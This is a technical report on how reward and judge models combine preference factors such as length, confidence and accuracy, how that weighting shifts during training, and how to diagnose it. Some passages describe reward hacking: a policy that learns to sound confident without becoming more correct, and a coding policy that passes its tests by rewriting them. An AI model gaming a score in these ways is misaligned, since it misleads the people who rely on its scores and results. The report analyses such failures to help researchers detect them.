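# Preference Entanglement in Reward and Judge Models: What It Is, How It Shifts in Training and How to Diagnose It

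## How reward and judge models turn preferences into scores

A reward model is a language model that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number that estimates how good people would find the response. A judge model follows written instructions, such as a rubric, to score a response or pick the better of two. Chatbot developers use both to choose among a chatbot's draft answers and to train the chatbot. The term "preference model" covers both.

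People like an answer for its accuracy, but also for its length, its tone or how confident it sounds. Each of these properties is a preference factor, and a preference model must combine them into a single score or verdict. The way it does this can entangle the factors, so that length, for example, counts as though it were accuracy, and can also let the weight of each factor shift during training.

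### From comparisons to probabilities

Suppose someone asks a chatbot what mitochondria do in a cell. Answer A correctly says, in one sentence, that they generate energy through cellular respiration. Answer B is long, fluent and confident, but it wrongly says that mitochondria make proteins by translating messenger RNA, which is the job of ribosomes. In *Probing Preference Representations*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) scored both answers with a public reward model, RM-Mistral-7B, which gave answer A 1.23 and answer B −0.92.

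Scores like these come from comparisons. A developer collects prompts, samples two responses to each, and asks an annotator which is better. Each record holds the prompt x, the chosen response and the rejected one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. But the record omits the annotator's reason for the choice, and that reason may be a bad one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that an annotator may reward confidence even in a wrong answer. An annotator who doesn't remember the relevant biology could easily pick B.

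To get from choices to scores, most reward models rely on a formula for paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every response has an underlying score r, and that an annotator chooses y₁ over y₂ with probability

P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and equal scores give one half. For the mitochondria pair, the gap is 1.23 − (−0.92) = 2.15, and σ(2.15) ≈ 0.896. The two scores therefore predict that about nine in ten annotators would choose A.

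Training adjusts the model so that the recorded choices become more probable. The quantity it pushes down, the loss, is for one record

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)).

The loss is −log 0.896 ≈ 0.110 if the annotator chose A and about 2.260 if the annotator chose B, because the gap then changes sign. Equal scores give a loss of log 2 ≈ 0.693 whichever response the annotator chose, and *OR Else* (2026) gives this value as a baseline for reading a training curve.

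The size of the correction also depends on the gap between the two scores. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) shows that each record's correction is weighted by one minus the probability that the model already assigns to the recorded choice. A record favouring A therefore has a weight of 0.104, while a mistaken record favouring B has a weight of 0.896, more than eight times as large. The correction becomes small once the model scores the recorded choice well above the other answer, whatever property of the answers produced the gap. If length alone produces a large gap, the model learns little about accuracy from that pair.

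Only the differences between scores matter. Lambert (2025), in a textbook also called *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that adding the same constant to every score leaves every probability unchanged. The score of 1.23 is therefore meaningful only relative to other scores, as in the difference of 2.15.

### Inside a reward model

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer, each token has a hidden state, a list of numbers that the network computes from that token and the ones before it. In Mistral 7B, the model that RM-Mistral-7B is built on, the list has 4,096 numbers, according to Liu and colleagues.

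To build a reward model, developers usually remove the layer that predicts the next token and attach a much smaller one, the reward head. Its input is the top-layer hidden state h at the last token, by which point the network has processed the whole prompt and response. Its output is

r = w · h + b.

The head multiplies each of the 4,096 numbers in h by a matching learned weight in w, sums the products, and adds a constant b. When two answers are compared, the constant cancels, so the gap between their scores is w · (h_A − h_B).

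A direction in this space is a vector of 4,096 numbers, scaled to length one. Its dot product with h measures how far h lies along it. If a direction u tracks a factor such as correctness, moving h one unit along u changes the score by w · u. Researchers look for such directions with probes, which are small classifiers fitted to hidden states.

A toy calculation shows why the score alone cannot reveal what the model responded to. Imagine that h_A and h_B differ in two respects only: A lies one unit higher along a correctness direction, and B one unit higher along a length direction at right angles to it. Now add answer C, just as wrong as B but four units longer than A. Here are three possible reward heads, with invented weights:

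| Weight on correctness | Weight on length | Score of A minus score of B | Score of A minus score of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.15 | 0 | 2.15 | 2.15 |
| 3.15 | 1.00 | 2.15 | −0.85 |
| 0 | −2.15 | 2.15 | 8.60 |

All three heads reproduce the observed gap of 2.15. The first rewards only correctness. The second rewards both correctness and length. It ranks the original pair correctly because correctness outweighs a little extra length, but it ranks the wrong answer first once that answer is long enough. The third only penalises length. Huo and colleagues raise this ambiguity about their own example, noting that the scores do not show whether RM-Mistral-7B captured correctness, verbosity or both.

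Training can change w, h or both. *CRISP* (2026), a project on culturally appropriate responses, added a randomly initialised head to Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters and trained the entire network for two passes through the data. The *OR Else* experiment instead froze a one-billion-parameter Llama model and trained only the head, a small network with its own hidden layer, on 8,000 pairs. When the model is frozen, the hidden state for a given answer stays the same, so any change in the answer's score must come from the head. With full training, the change could come from the head, the hidden states or both. To tell these apart, researchers need checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights saved at different points in training.

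### Judge models

A judge model keeps the layer that predicts the next token and writes its assessment in words. Lambert reprints the judge prompt from MT-Bench, a test of chat models. The prompt lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail as criteria, along with instructions to disregard the length and order of the answers and to give a verdict of A, B or a tie. Depth and detail usually take more words, so the instruction to disregard length is in tension with those two criteria.

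Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RM-R1*, treat judging formally as text generation. Given x and two responses, the judge produces a judgment one token at a time, and the verdict is part of that text. No single vector w holds the weights of the factors, and two runs on the same pair can end differently. (Lambert mentions the usual remedy, setting the sampling temperature, which controls randomness, to zero.)

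The judge model RM-R1 first classifies each prompt as "reasoning" or "chat". For reasoning prompts, it solves the problem itself and then compares the responses with its solution. For chat prompts, it writes a weighted rubric before comparing the responses. The mitochondria question could fit either class, since the instructions put domain knowledge under reasoning and factual conversation under chat. The judge would work out the right answer before comparing A with B only if it classified the question as reasoning.

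When a judge scores by rubric, the total is often a weighted sum. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write it as r = Σ wₖ · sₖ, where sₖ is the score on criterion k and wₖ its weight. Anyone can read the weights, which is an advantage over a reward head. But each sₖ may come from a language model, and the sum does not prevent an answer's length and confident tone from raising its accuracy score too.

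Whether judges or conventional reward models rank responses better depends on the test. Lambert writes that judges tend to trail reward models on reward-model benchmarks. However, Chen and colleagues' best 32-billion-parameter judge averages 81.5% over three benchmarks, against 78.8% for the best conventional reward model in their comparison. The judge's higher average comes from RM-Bench, and the reward model still leads on the other two, RewardBench and RMB. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of large Chinese models, the developers dropped conventional reward models altogether and used rubric-guided judging for tasks without an automatic check.

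### Optimising against the score

Once developers have a preference model, they use it to change what a chatbot produces. The chatbot being optimised is called the policy, π, and is a language model that assigns a probability to every possible response. The version before optimisation is called the reference policy, π_ref.

The simpler method, best-of-N selection, leaves the policy's weights unchanged. The policy writes N responses, the preference model scores them, and the system returns the one with the highest score. The middle head in the table ranks the long wrong answer C above A. If 2% of the policy's responses look like C and nothing scores higher, the system returns such a response 28% of the time with N = 16 and 87% of the time with N = 100. The head's flaw is the same in both cases, but a larger sample is more likely to include a response that exploits it.

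Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is a common measure of how far this moves the output. It is the average of log(π / π_ref) over responses from the new distribution, and it is zero when the two distributions are the same. For best-of-N, *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) gives the bound log N − (N − 1)/N, which is about 1.84 for N = 16 and 3.62 for N = 100. Earlier papers treated this expression as the exact value, but *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) cites newer proofs that it is only an upper bound.

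Reinforcement learning, by contrast, changes the policy itself. The policy writes responses, the preference model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. To keep the policy from wandering off, developers subtract a penalty for leaving the reference policy, so the goal is to maximise

average r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible policy for this goal has a simple form, and *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives it in a few lines. Fix a prompt, and require the probabilities to sum to one by means of a multiplier λ. Setting the derivative with respect to π(y) to zero gives

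r(y) − β (log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) + 1) + λ = 0,

and rearranging gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β).

So the ideal policy multiplies each of the reference policy's probabilities by exp(score/β), up to normalisation. The middle head scores C 0.85 above A, so optimisation multiplies the odds of C against A by exp(0.85/β). Suppose the reference policy writes A 50 times as often as C. At β = 1 the factor is about 2.3, and A is still about 21 times as likely as C. At β = 0.1 the factor is about 4,900, and C becomes nearly 100 times as likely as A.

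Real training only approximates this optimum. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, set β to 0.0001 and trained for 6,000 steps with proximal policy optimisation, a standard algorithm. At the optimum for that β, a one-point score gap would multiply the odds by e^10,000, so in such a run the amount of training limits how far the policy goes much more than the penalty does. Best-of-N and reinforcement learning are also related. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* cites a proof that best-of-N approaches the KL-constrained solution asymptotically.

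Both methods make the preference model score responses unlike those it learned from. Liu and colleagues stress that an optimised policy may favour outputs that were rare or absent in the preference data, so good accuracy on held-out comparisons does not guarantee good behaviour after optimisation. If the training pairs had contained answers like B but none as long as C, the first two heads in the table would have looked equally good until the policy started writing answers like C.

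### Three meanings of "optimisation pressure"

"Optimisation pressure" can refer to the training of the preference model itself. During this training, the responses and labels stay fixed while the loss changes w and the hidden states, and more pressure means more steps or more passes through the data. Lambert reports that developers most often stop after one pass to avoid overfitting. A judge model can be trained under the same kind of pressure. RM-R1, for example, received a reward of +1 when its verdict matched the label and −1 when it did not. A judge that developers only prompt does not go through this training.

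More often, the phrase describes training a policy against a fixed score. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses it this way and measures the pressure by the policy's KL budget, K. The preference model's weights stay fixed, but the responses it scores change, and so different tendencies of the model come to matter. Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human annotators and trained much smaller reward models on up to 300,000 of its comparisons. They found that the true gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons. Past a certain point, a larger KL budget therefore brings no further gain without more data. Because M enters through a logarithm, doubling the budget that the data can support requires roughly squaring the number of comparisons.

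Finally, developers may update both models in turn. In each round of their experiments, Wolf and colleagues sampled responses from the latest policy, labelled them using a larger reward model in place of people, trained a new reward model, and optimised the policy again. Overoptimisation, where the policy overfits to the score without a matching gain in true quality, shrank from round to round, but a little remained after four. The policy had only 410 million parameters, so the size of the effect may not carry over to large systems. Each round's reward model started from the same initial checkpoint, so comparing rounds two and three means comparing two separately trained models rather than tracking changes in one model.

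Other schemes repeat this loop more often. *EvoRS* (2026) describes a reward system that is due for revision after every fixed number of policy updates, and *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) alternates between updating the evaluator and updating the policy. In *DeepSeek-V4*, one network is both policy and evaluator, so any training step that changes how it writes can also change how it judges. A rise in the average score could then come from a change in the answers or in the scoring. Rescoring the same mitochondria answers with an earlier and a later checkpoint isolates the change in scoring, while scoring old and new answers with one saved checkpoint isolates the change in the answers.

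## What it means for preference factors to be entangled and to shift

"Preference entanglement" is not an established term, and researchers use related terms in different ways. *Value Entanglement* (Cho, Li and Leshinskaya, 2026) comes closest to the sense that matters for reward and judge models. It applies the term to language models that confuse different kinds of good, for example by rating a sentence's grammar lower because the sentence describes something immoral. The meaning of "disentanglement" also varies. *On Disentangled Representations Learned From Correlated Data* (2020) uses it only for representations in which each dimension tracks exactly one underlying factor. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) uses it to mean that only a few hidden factors are active for any one response, so one of those factors could still combine length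 with accuracy.

"Gradient entanglement" is a separate phenomenon. It arises in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy straight from preference pairs, without a separate reward model, by widening the gap between the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, showed that one training step changes the two log-probabilities by roughly

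Δ log π(chosen) ≈ C (‖a‖² − a · b),
Δ log π(rejected) ≈ C (a · b − ‖b‖²),

where a and b are the gradients of the chosen and rejected log-probabilities and C is a positive number. Suppose ‖a‖² = 4, ‖b‖² = 9 and a · b = 5. The changes are then −C and −4C, so the gap widens by 3C even though the chosen response has become less likely. Yuan and colleagues saw both log-probabilities drift down in Llama-3 8B and up in Mistral 7B. This effect links the probabilities of two responses. It can occur even when the responses differ in accuracy alone, so it says nothing about whether a model confuses accuracy with length.

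### Data, hidden states and scores

Preference factors can be entangled in the preference data, in a preference model's hidden states, or in its score. Any of these can happen without the other two. The literature has no standard definitions for these three kinds of entanglement, so this report uses working definitions.

Two factors show data entanglement when they vary together across the preference data. *JudgmentBench* (2026), which compares rubrics with preference judgments, is an extreme case because the longer output was also the higher-quality one in 99.3% of its original comparisons. A reward model trained on entangled data may still keep the factors separate. Its hidden states could represent length and correctness along separate directions, and its head could put all its weight on correctness, like the head with weights 2.15 and 0 in the mitochondria example. The causal definition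 in *Desiderata for Representation Learning* (2021) allows for this, since it counts correlated features as disentangled as long as they do not cause one another.

Representation entanglement means that one factor can't be read or changed in the hidden states without the other. A claim of this kind should specify the type of probe, since a linear probe may fail to separate factors that a more flexible one can. Suppose politeness and formality both move the hidden state along the same direction, so that it contains only their sum. No probe could then distinguish a polite, casual answer from a curt, formal one. But if the reward head gives that direction no weight, neither factor affects the score. The factors also need not be linked in the preference data, because they may have become entangled during the language model's original training. Cho and colleagues found value entanglement in base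 models, before any instruction tuning.

Their experiment shows how to test for entanglement. They wrote 17 sentences about acts ranging from very immoral to very moral, and made four versions of each with increasing numbers of grammatical errors. People's ratings of morality and grammar were almost uncorrelated across the 68 sentences (r = 0.05). For Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, the correlation was 0.46. The model rated grammar on a scale from −10 to 10. It gave −3.77 to a well-formed sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop, and 9.29 to a well-formed sentence about funding clean water.

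Cho and colleagues found a moral direction in the hidden states by subtracting the average state for immoral sentences from the average for moral ones, and found a grammatical direction the same way. The sentences' positions along the two directions correlated at up to 0.75. In a companion test on prices, reversing the moral component of the hidden states raised the correlation between Qwen's valuations and real retail prices from 0.20 to 0.55 at the best layer, so the overlap was affecting the model's answers. Closed models' ratings mostly separated grammar from morality, but several still mixed morality with price. All these models were rating sentences on request, so the results are only indirect evidence about reward models.

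Correlated positions can also overstate how entangled two factors are. Suppose two uncorrelated factors of equal variance have directions a and b at 60° to each other. Positions along a and b then correlate at 0.8. But the direction a − 0.5b is at right angles to b, so a probe along it measures a's factor without picking up any of b's. A fitted probe can find that direction, while a simple difference of averages may not.

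The test set also matters, because if long answers in it tend to be correct, accurate readings of length and correctness will correlate. *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (2021) shows that no method can encode correlated factors in statistically independent parts of a representation, even with every factor labelled, and proposes conditional independence as the right standard. *BiasReducer* (2026) raises a related problem for reward models. If the chosen answer is longer and more confident than the rejected one, the difference between their hidden states may reflect length and confidence together. Cho and colleagues avoided both problems by testing on sentences in which the factors were uncorrelated.

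Representation entanglement is easy to confuse with superposition, which *Toy Models of Superposition*, an Anthropic study, describes as a network representing more features than it has dimensions, with some interference between them. Features in superposition can still be recovered separately. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) requires that some decoder can recover each feature's value to within a chosen tolerance. It calls the superposition linear if a linear decoder is enough and non-linear otherwise. Non-linearly superposed factors would therefore appear entangled when tested with a linear probe, although a non-linear decoder could separate them. Superposition and entanglement do overlap when features are correlated. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on word lists from internet text and found that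 the networks arranged features according to which ones occurred together. Interference between them then helped reconstruct the input, so placing correlated features close together can improve a network's reconstruction.

Score entanglement is about how the score changes when one factor changes and the others stay the same. Any score that adds up several factors lets a gain in one make up for a loss in another, which is not a fault in itself, so the definition must specify how much each factor is meant to be worth. A score entangles length with accuracy if extra length alone earns credit meant for accuracy, or if the length of an answer changes how much its accuracy counts. Where length is meant to be worth nothing, the reward should stay the same when, for example, a mathematical solution is made longer but no better. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in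 RLHF* (2026) calls this standard causal invariance.

A score can fail this test even when the factors are separate in the data and hidden states. Suppose long and short answers in the training pairs are equally accurate, and the model represents length and accuracy along separate directions, but annotators like long answers for their own sake. The head will learn to reward length because longer answers get better labels. Such annotators are easy to find. In the human ratings that *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) analysed, length had the strongest association with ratings of any feature, even after controlling for the prompt, the model that wrote the response and the response's position.

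### Measuring reliance

Whether a factor influences a score at all matters less in practice than how much. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, measure this with a regression. Put the listed factors of a response, such as its length, confidence and accuracy, into a column Φ, and let r be its score. The linear reliance of the score on the factors is

g = E[Φ Φᵀ]⁻¹ E[Φ r],

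where E is the average over a chosen distribution of prompts and responses. With every quantity measured from its average, these are the coefficients of an ordinary least-squares regression. Each one estimates how much the score changes with its factor when the other listed factors stay fixed. The part of the score that the regression leaves over is uncorrelated with every factor on the list.

Because g is an average over a distribution, it depends on that distribution as well as on the model and the list of factors. For example, suppose a reward model's score rises by one point per 100 words up to 300 words and then stays flat. Its reliance on length is one point per 100 words on answers of 50 to 300 words, and zero on answers of 400 to 600 words. Someone who measured only the long answers would wrongly conclude that length doesn't affect the score.

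Lamparth and colleagues therefore distinguish two distributions. The audit distribution is the fixed set of prompts and responses on which researchers test a preference model, and the policy-induced distribution is the set of responses that an optimised policy produces. Reliance measured on one may not hold on the other. People's weights also vary with the conversation. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, the weight people gave to length rose by 1.38 points for each standard deviation of prompt length, and by 1.68 points in conversations about controversial topics. A reward model that imitated these people perfectly would therefore rely on length more for some sets of prompts than for others.

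Adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt can change g, even though it changes neither the comparisons nor the ideal policy. Subtracting each prompt's average from its scores and factors removes this problem. Also, g describes an association across existing responses, so it may differ from the effect of editing an answer to make it longer. Leaving a factor off the list can cause this difference.

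### The same weights on different answers

Take a score that gives equal weight to quality and length, both standardised to have mean zero and variance one:

r = 0.5 · quality + 0.5 · length.

Let ρ be the correlation between quality and length. The variance of r is (1 + ρ)/2, and so is its covariance with quality. Dividing the covariance by the standard deviation of r gives

correlation of r with quality = √((1 + ρ)/2).

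*MER-R1* (2026), a paper on training models to recognise emotions, proves the same formula for the sum of two standardised rewards. If quality and length are jointly Gaussian, the score ranks a random pair of responses correctly by quality with probability 1/2 + arcsin(c)/π, where c is the correlation just given. The last two columns of the table show the reliance on length, first with quality included in the list of factors and then without it.

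| Correlation of quality and length | Correlation of score and quality | Pairs ranked correctly | Reliance on length, quality listed | Reliance on length, quality omitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.95 | 90% | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 0 | 0.71 | 75% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| −0.5 | 0.50 | 67% | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The formula for r is the same in every row, but its accuracy falls from 90% to 67% because the responses change. An auditor who saw the fall might suspect that training had damaged the reward model, and one who regressed the score on length alone might report that its length bias had shrunk by almost three quarters. When the regression includes both factors, the measured reliance correctly stays at 0.50. The 90% in the top row doesn't prove that the model judges quality well, because the model picks the longer response as often as the better one.

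Selection alone can produce this change. If quality and length start out uncorrelated, the score is their sum, and a system keeps the highest-scoring of 16 responses each time, the correlation among the winners is about −0.54. The winners have similar scores, so those with less quality tend to have more length. The best of 16 Gaussian draws has only about 0.295 times the variance of a single draw, while selection leaves the variance of the difference between quality and length unchanged. With a linear score and Gaussian factors, the ideal KL-penalised policy instead raises the averages without changing the correlation.

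### Four kinds of shift

In the quality and length example, the responses change while the weights stay fixed. This is the only kind of shift that can occur when a policy trains against a frozen reward model. The other three kinds require a change in the preference model itself, and the formula r = w · h + b shows where to look for them.

The head may change while the hidden states stay the same. If the weights in w go from 2.15 on correctness and 0 on length to 3.15 on correctness and 1.00 on length, the model starts to reward length. The score gap between the two original mitochondria answers stays at 2.15, so that pair alone would not reveal the change.

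The hidden direction for a factor can also move. Suppose training rotates all the hidden states and w in the same way. Every product w · h stays the same, and so does reliance on every factor. But a frozen probe, one kept from an earlier checkpoint, now points in the wrong direction and may seem to show that the model no longer represents the factor. A probe refitted on the later checkpoint still detects it. If the hidden states rotate but w doesn't, the score changes. For example, when w has length 2 and points along the correctness direction, rotating that direction by 60° cuts the reward for one unit of correctness from 2 to 1.

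Finally, a factor may stop being readable, even with a refitted probe. No new linear head can then restore the model's reliance on that factor, which makes this change much harder to repair than a head shift.

Most of the evidence on how often each of these happens comes from image classifiers. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) found that classifiers relying on superficial features usually still encoded the relevant ones. On ColorMNIST, a set of coloured handwritten digits, the relevant features could be read with nearly the best possible accuracy even from networks that had scored 0% on their worst group of images. For these networks, changing the last layer is enough to change which features they rely on. *Complexity Matters* (2024) attributes the success of such retraining to lower weights on the neurons that carry the superficial feature.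 It also found that networks came to rely less on that feature during ordinary training when it was only weakly correlated with the label, but kept relying on it heavily when the correlation was strong.

The effects of a perfect correlation are harder to undo. *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (2023) used images that paired a photograph with a digit that perfectly predicted the label during training. Retraining the last layer raised accuracy on the photographs from 49.24% to 68.12%, well below the 87.75% of a network without the shortcut. Some of the missing information may have been lost before the last layer. The network could still tell vehicles from animals 96.83% of the time, so a factor can lose its finer distinctions while the broad ones remain readable.

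### What preference data leave undetermined

All this assumes that the factors can be told apart, and comparisons alone may not be enough for that. In *JudgmentBench*, length and quality almost always favor the same output, so annotators' choices fit a preference for quality about as well as a preference for length. The researchers reversed which output was longer in some pairs and had annotators judge them again, but concluded that even this could not isolate length bias, because longer outputs may contain more useful analysis and rewriting may change the quality. *BA-DPO* (2026), a method for correcting a declared bias during DPO, has a similar limit because it needs comparisons in which the declared attribute is the same on both sides. If the attribute is being the longer answer, 99.5% of the comparisons in the MultiPref dataset differ on it, so almost none are left for learning the reward.

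Strongly correlated factors are at least separable in principle, given enough exceptions. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) shows that researchers can estimate the average effect of one factor with the others held constant, provided that the recorded factors are sufficient and that they overlap, meaning that the data cover the relevant combinations. Annotators' habits are a different sort of obstacle, and more data doesn't remove it. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) models the log-odds of choosing one answer over another as

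log-odds = β · (difference in reward) + η,

where β is how much attention the annotator pays and η is a default, such as a habit of picking the longer answer. Suppose annotators choose A over B 90% of the time, which means log-odds of about 2.20. Perhaps A is better by 2.20, with full attention (β = 1) and no default. But perhaps B is better by 1, annotators pay half attention, and a default of 2.70 in favour of A outweighs it. Both accounts predict exactly the same choices. The paper proves that such an alternative exists for any candidate reward, so a larger reward model or more comparisons of the same kind cannot settle the matter.

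*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) shows that asking annotators to choose between two responses does not provide enough information to identify correlations in people's preferences across responses, but asking them to pick the best of three does.

Recovering hidden factors without knowing them in advance is harder still. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018) proved that this is impossible in general without assumptions about both the model and the data. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) sets out assumptions that make part of the task possible for preference data.

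Their first theorem requires a measured stand-in, S, for the unwanted factor, such as length or the presence of a flattering phrase. It assumes that an invertible function generates the prompt and response from hidden variables, some of which depend on S. Ng and colleagues call the others, which are independent of S, bias-free. The theorem also assumes that any event involving the S-dependent variables has a different probability under at least two values of S. Under these conditions, a model that reproduces the joint distribution of the text and S can recover the bias-free variables up to an invertible transformation. The proof is by contradiction. The recovered variables must have the same distribution for every value of S, but if they contained any trace of the S-dependent variables, the probability of some event involving them would change with S.

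This guarantee covers recovery of the bias-free variables only as a block, so accuracy and tone could remain mixed together inside it. "Bias-free" also means only that the variables are independent of S, not that they are good. If S is length and thorough answers tend to be long, thoroughness depends on S and falls outside the block. A reward model trained only on the block would then lose a quality that people value.

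Their second theorem doesn't need S and instead uses disagreement between annotators. It assumes that each annotator's reward is a linear function of some subset of the hidden variables, and that the variables and the annotators' weights vary enough. Under these assumptions, one can recover the variables that all annotators share. Ng and colleagues need two more conditions to conclude that these are the bias-free variables: every annotator must respond to every bias-free variable, and no unwanted variable may influence every annotator. If all annotators preferred longer responses, the second condition would fail and the method would count length as bias-free.

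Ng and colleagues tested only the version with a known S. On synthetic data, the recovered variables matched the true ones with an average R² of 0.83, where 1 is perfect. They then trained reward models on question-answering data in which an inserted phrase, "Yes, you are right.", usually accompanied the preferred answer. When they varied how often the phrase accompanied the preferred answer at test time, their method's worst accuracy was 63%, against 47% for an ordinary reward model and 49% for random scores. This is a real improvement, but they tested only one artificial phrase, and 63% is not high.

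### When a mixed score is justified

Some of what looks like entanglement is good inference. Suppose a judge model cannot check the facts in an answer, but has learned that confident answers are right 80% of the time and hedged ones 50%. It should score confident answers higher, because tone is the best evidence it has. If it could check the facts, tone would add nothing to its estimate of correctness, and scoring confident answers higher would need another justification.

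Lamparth and colleagues call a factor spurious on the audit distribution if knowing it doesn't change the expected true reward once the prompt and the other listed factors are known. Confidence may therefore be spurious when correctness is on the list and relevant when it isn't. Length is harder to classify because it can improve an answer directly, by making it more comprehensive, but also goes along with hedging and flattery. Removing all of its influence can discard useful information and lower the true reward, which Lamparth and colleagues call overcorrection.

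Optimisation can remove the justification for treating confidence as a sign of correctness. In the example, suppose half the answers are confident and half hedged, so that 65% are right overall. A policy trained against the judge learns to sound confident every time, without learning any more facts. Confident answers are now right only 65% of the time, but the judge, whose weights suited the old answers, still scores them as though the figure were 80%.

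At that point, the policy is reward hacking, meaning that it raises its score without a matching gain in true quality. Hacking happens under optimisation, whereas score entanglement is a property of the preference model and can go unnoticed while nobody optimises against it. Hacking can also occur without entanglement. For example, a coding policy that passes its tests by rewriting them exploits a score with only one factor, the number of tests passed. Removing one entangled factor doesn't necessarily stop the hacking, because the policy may exploit another instead, which Lamparth and colleagues call reward bias substitution. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) defines preference instability as a different problem, in which a reward model's preference flips when someone rewords a response without changing its meaning.

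## How training ties factors together, and what to check in the data first

A reward model can come to reward length even when annotators care only about quality. To see why, take a reward head that reads two factors, quality and length, with weights w_q and w_ℓ. Let q be how much better the chosen response is than the rejected one, and ℓ how much longer. One gradient step on the Bradley–Terry loss, with learning rate η, changes the weights by

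Δw_q = η · average of (1 − p) · q,
Δw_ℓ = η · average of (1 − p) · ℓ,

where p is the probability that the model already assigns to the recorded choice.

If both weights start at zero, p is one half for every pair, so the first step changes each factor's weight in proportion to that factor's average difference between chosen and rejected responses. Suppose quality alone decides the labels, but differences in quality and length correlate at 0.8 across pairs. If both differences are roughly Gaussian and measured in standard deviations, a response that is one unit better is on average 0.8 units longer. The average difference in length between chosen and rejected responses is therefore 0.8 times the average difference in quality, and the first step raises the length weight by 0.8 times as much as the quality weight.

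The scale at which the model encodes each factor can matter even more. If the hidden states represent length at three times the scale of quality, every length difference in the update is three times as large, and the weight on length comes out at 3 × 0.8 = 2.4 times the weight on quality. The score then multiplies that weight by the enlarged length feature. One standard deviation of length therefore moves the score 3 × 2.4 = 7.2 times as much as one standard deviation of quality. (These figures are for plain gradient descent. Adam, a common optimiser that rescales each weight's updates, moves both weights by about the same amount in its first step, which makes the last ratio 3.)

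When developers train the whole network, the loss also changes the hidden states, pushing the chosen response's hidden state along w and the rejected one's in the opposite direction. Once w has a component along the response-length direction, this push moves both factors together, so score entanglement can spread into the representation. Later fine-tuning on a narrow task can shift the factors' directions again.

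### What later training corrects

Further training can undo the early credit for length, because p soon differs from pair to pair. Suppose the weights have reached 1 for quality and 0.8 for length. In one pair, the chosen response is one unit better and two units longer. The score gap is 2.6, so the correction has a weight of only 0.07. In another pair, the chosen response is one unit better but two units shorter. The gap is −0.6, so the correction has a weight of 0.65, about nine times as large. The second pair is a conflict pair, meaning that the better response is worse on a superficial factor. It lowers the weight on length much more than the agreeing pair raises it.

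Conflict pairs become scarcer as the correlation rises. At 0.8, only about one pair in five is a conflict pair, which slows the correction. While score gaps are small, the loss is close to quadratic, so the path of the weights has a simple solution. Training is fast at raising both weights together and slow at raising one while lowering the other. The two speeds differ by a factor of (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation, and this factor is 9 when ρ = 0.8. With a learning rate of 0.1 and every pair used in each step, the weight on length grows for about 54 steps, when it reaches 59% of the weight on quality. That ratio falls to 22% after 200 steps and 10% after about 340. If the model encodes length at three times the scale, the speeds differ by a factor of about 29 instead of 9.

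With enough data and training steps, the weight on length returns to zero, provided that annotators' choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula and the model can estimate quality accurately. The second condition often fails. If the model's estimate of quality has a random error with a quarter of the variance of quality, length carries information that the estimate lacks. Even with unlimited data of the same kind, the best possible head then gives length 0.56 times the weight it gives the estimate.

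Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, analyse lasting reliance of this sort in DPO, whose loss has the same form. They trace it to two properties of the preference data: an average difference in the superficial feature between chosen and rejected responses, and a correlation between that feature and the ones that matter. In the two-factor example, near zero weights, the best weight on length is proportional to

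μ_ℓ − ρ · μ_q,

where μ_ℓ and μ_q are the average leads of the chosen responses in length and quality. When the model reads quality perfectly, μ_ℓ equals ρ · μ_q and the two effects cancel. Otherwise some reliance remains.

The formula also shows that balancing the data so that chosen and rejected responses have the same average length can teach the head to penalise length. This happens if the correlation remains, because the expression then becomes negative. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) makes the related point that cancelling the average difference does not remove the leakage through correlation.

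Even when the optimum puts no weight on length, the usual single pass through the data may end well before the model reaches it. Random labelling errors shrink the average leads in quality and length by the same proportion, so the ratio in the first update stays at 0.8. But the errors also weaken the evidence from conflict pairs, and with few pairs the fitted weight on length can be far from zero by chance.

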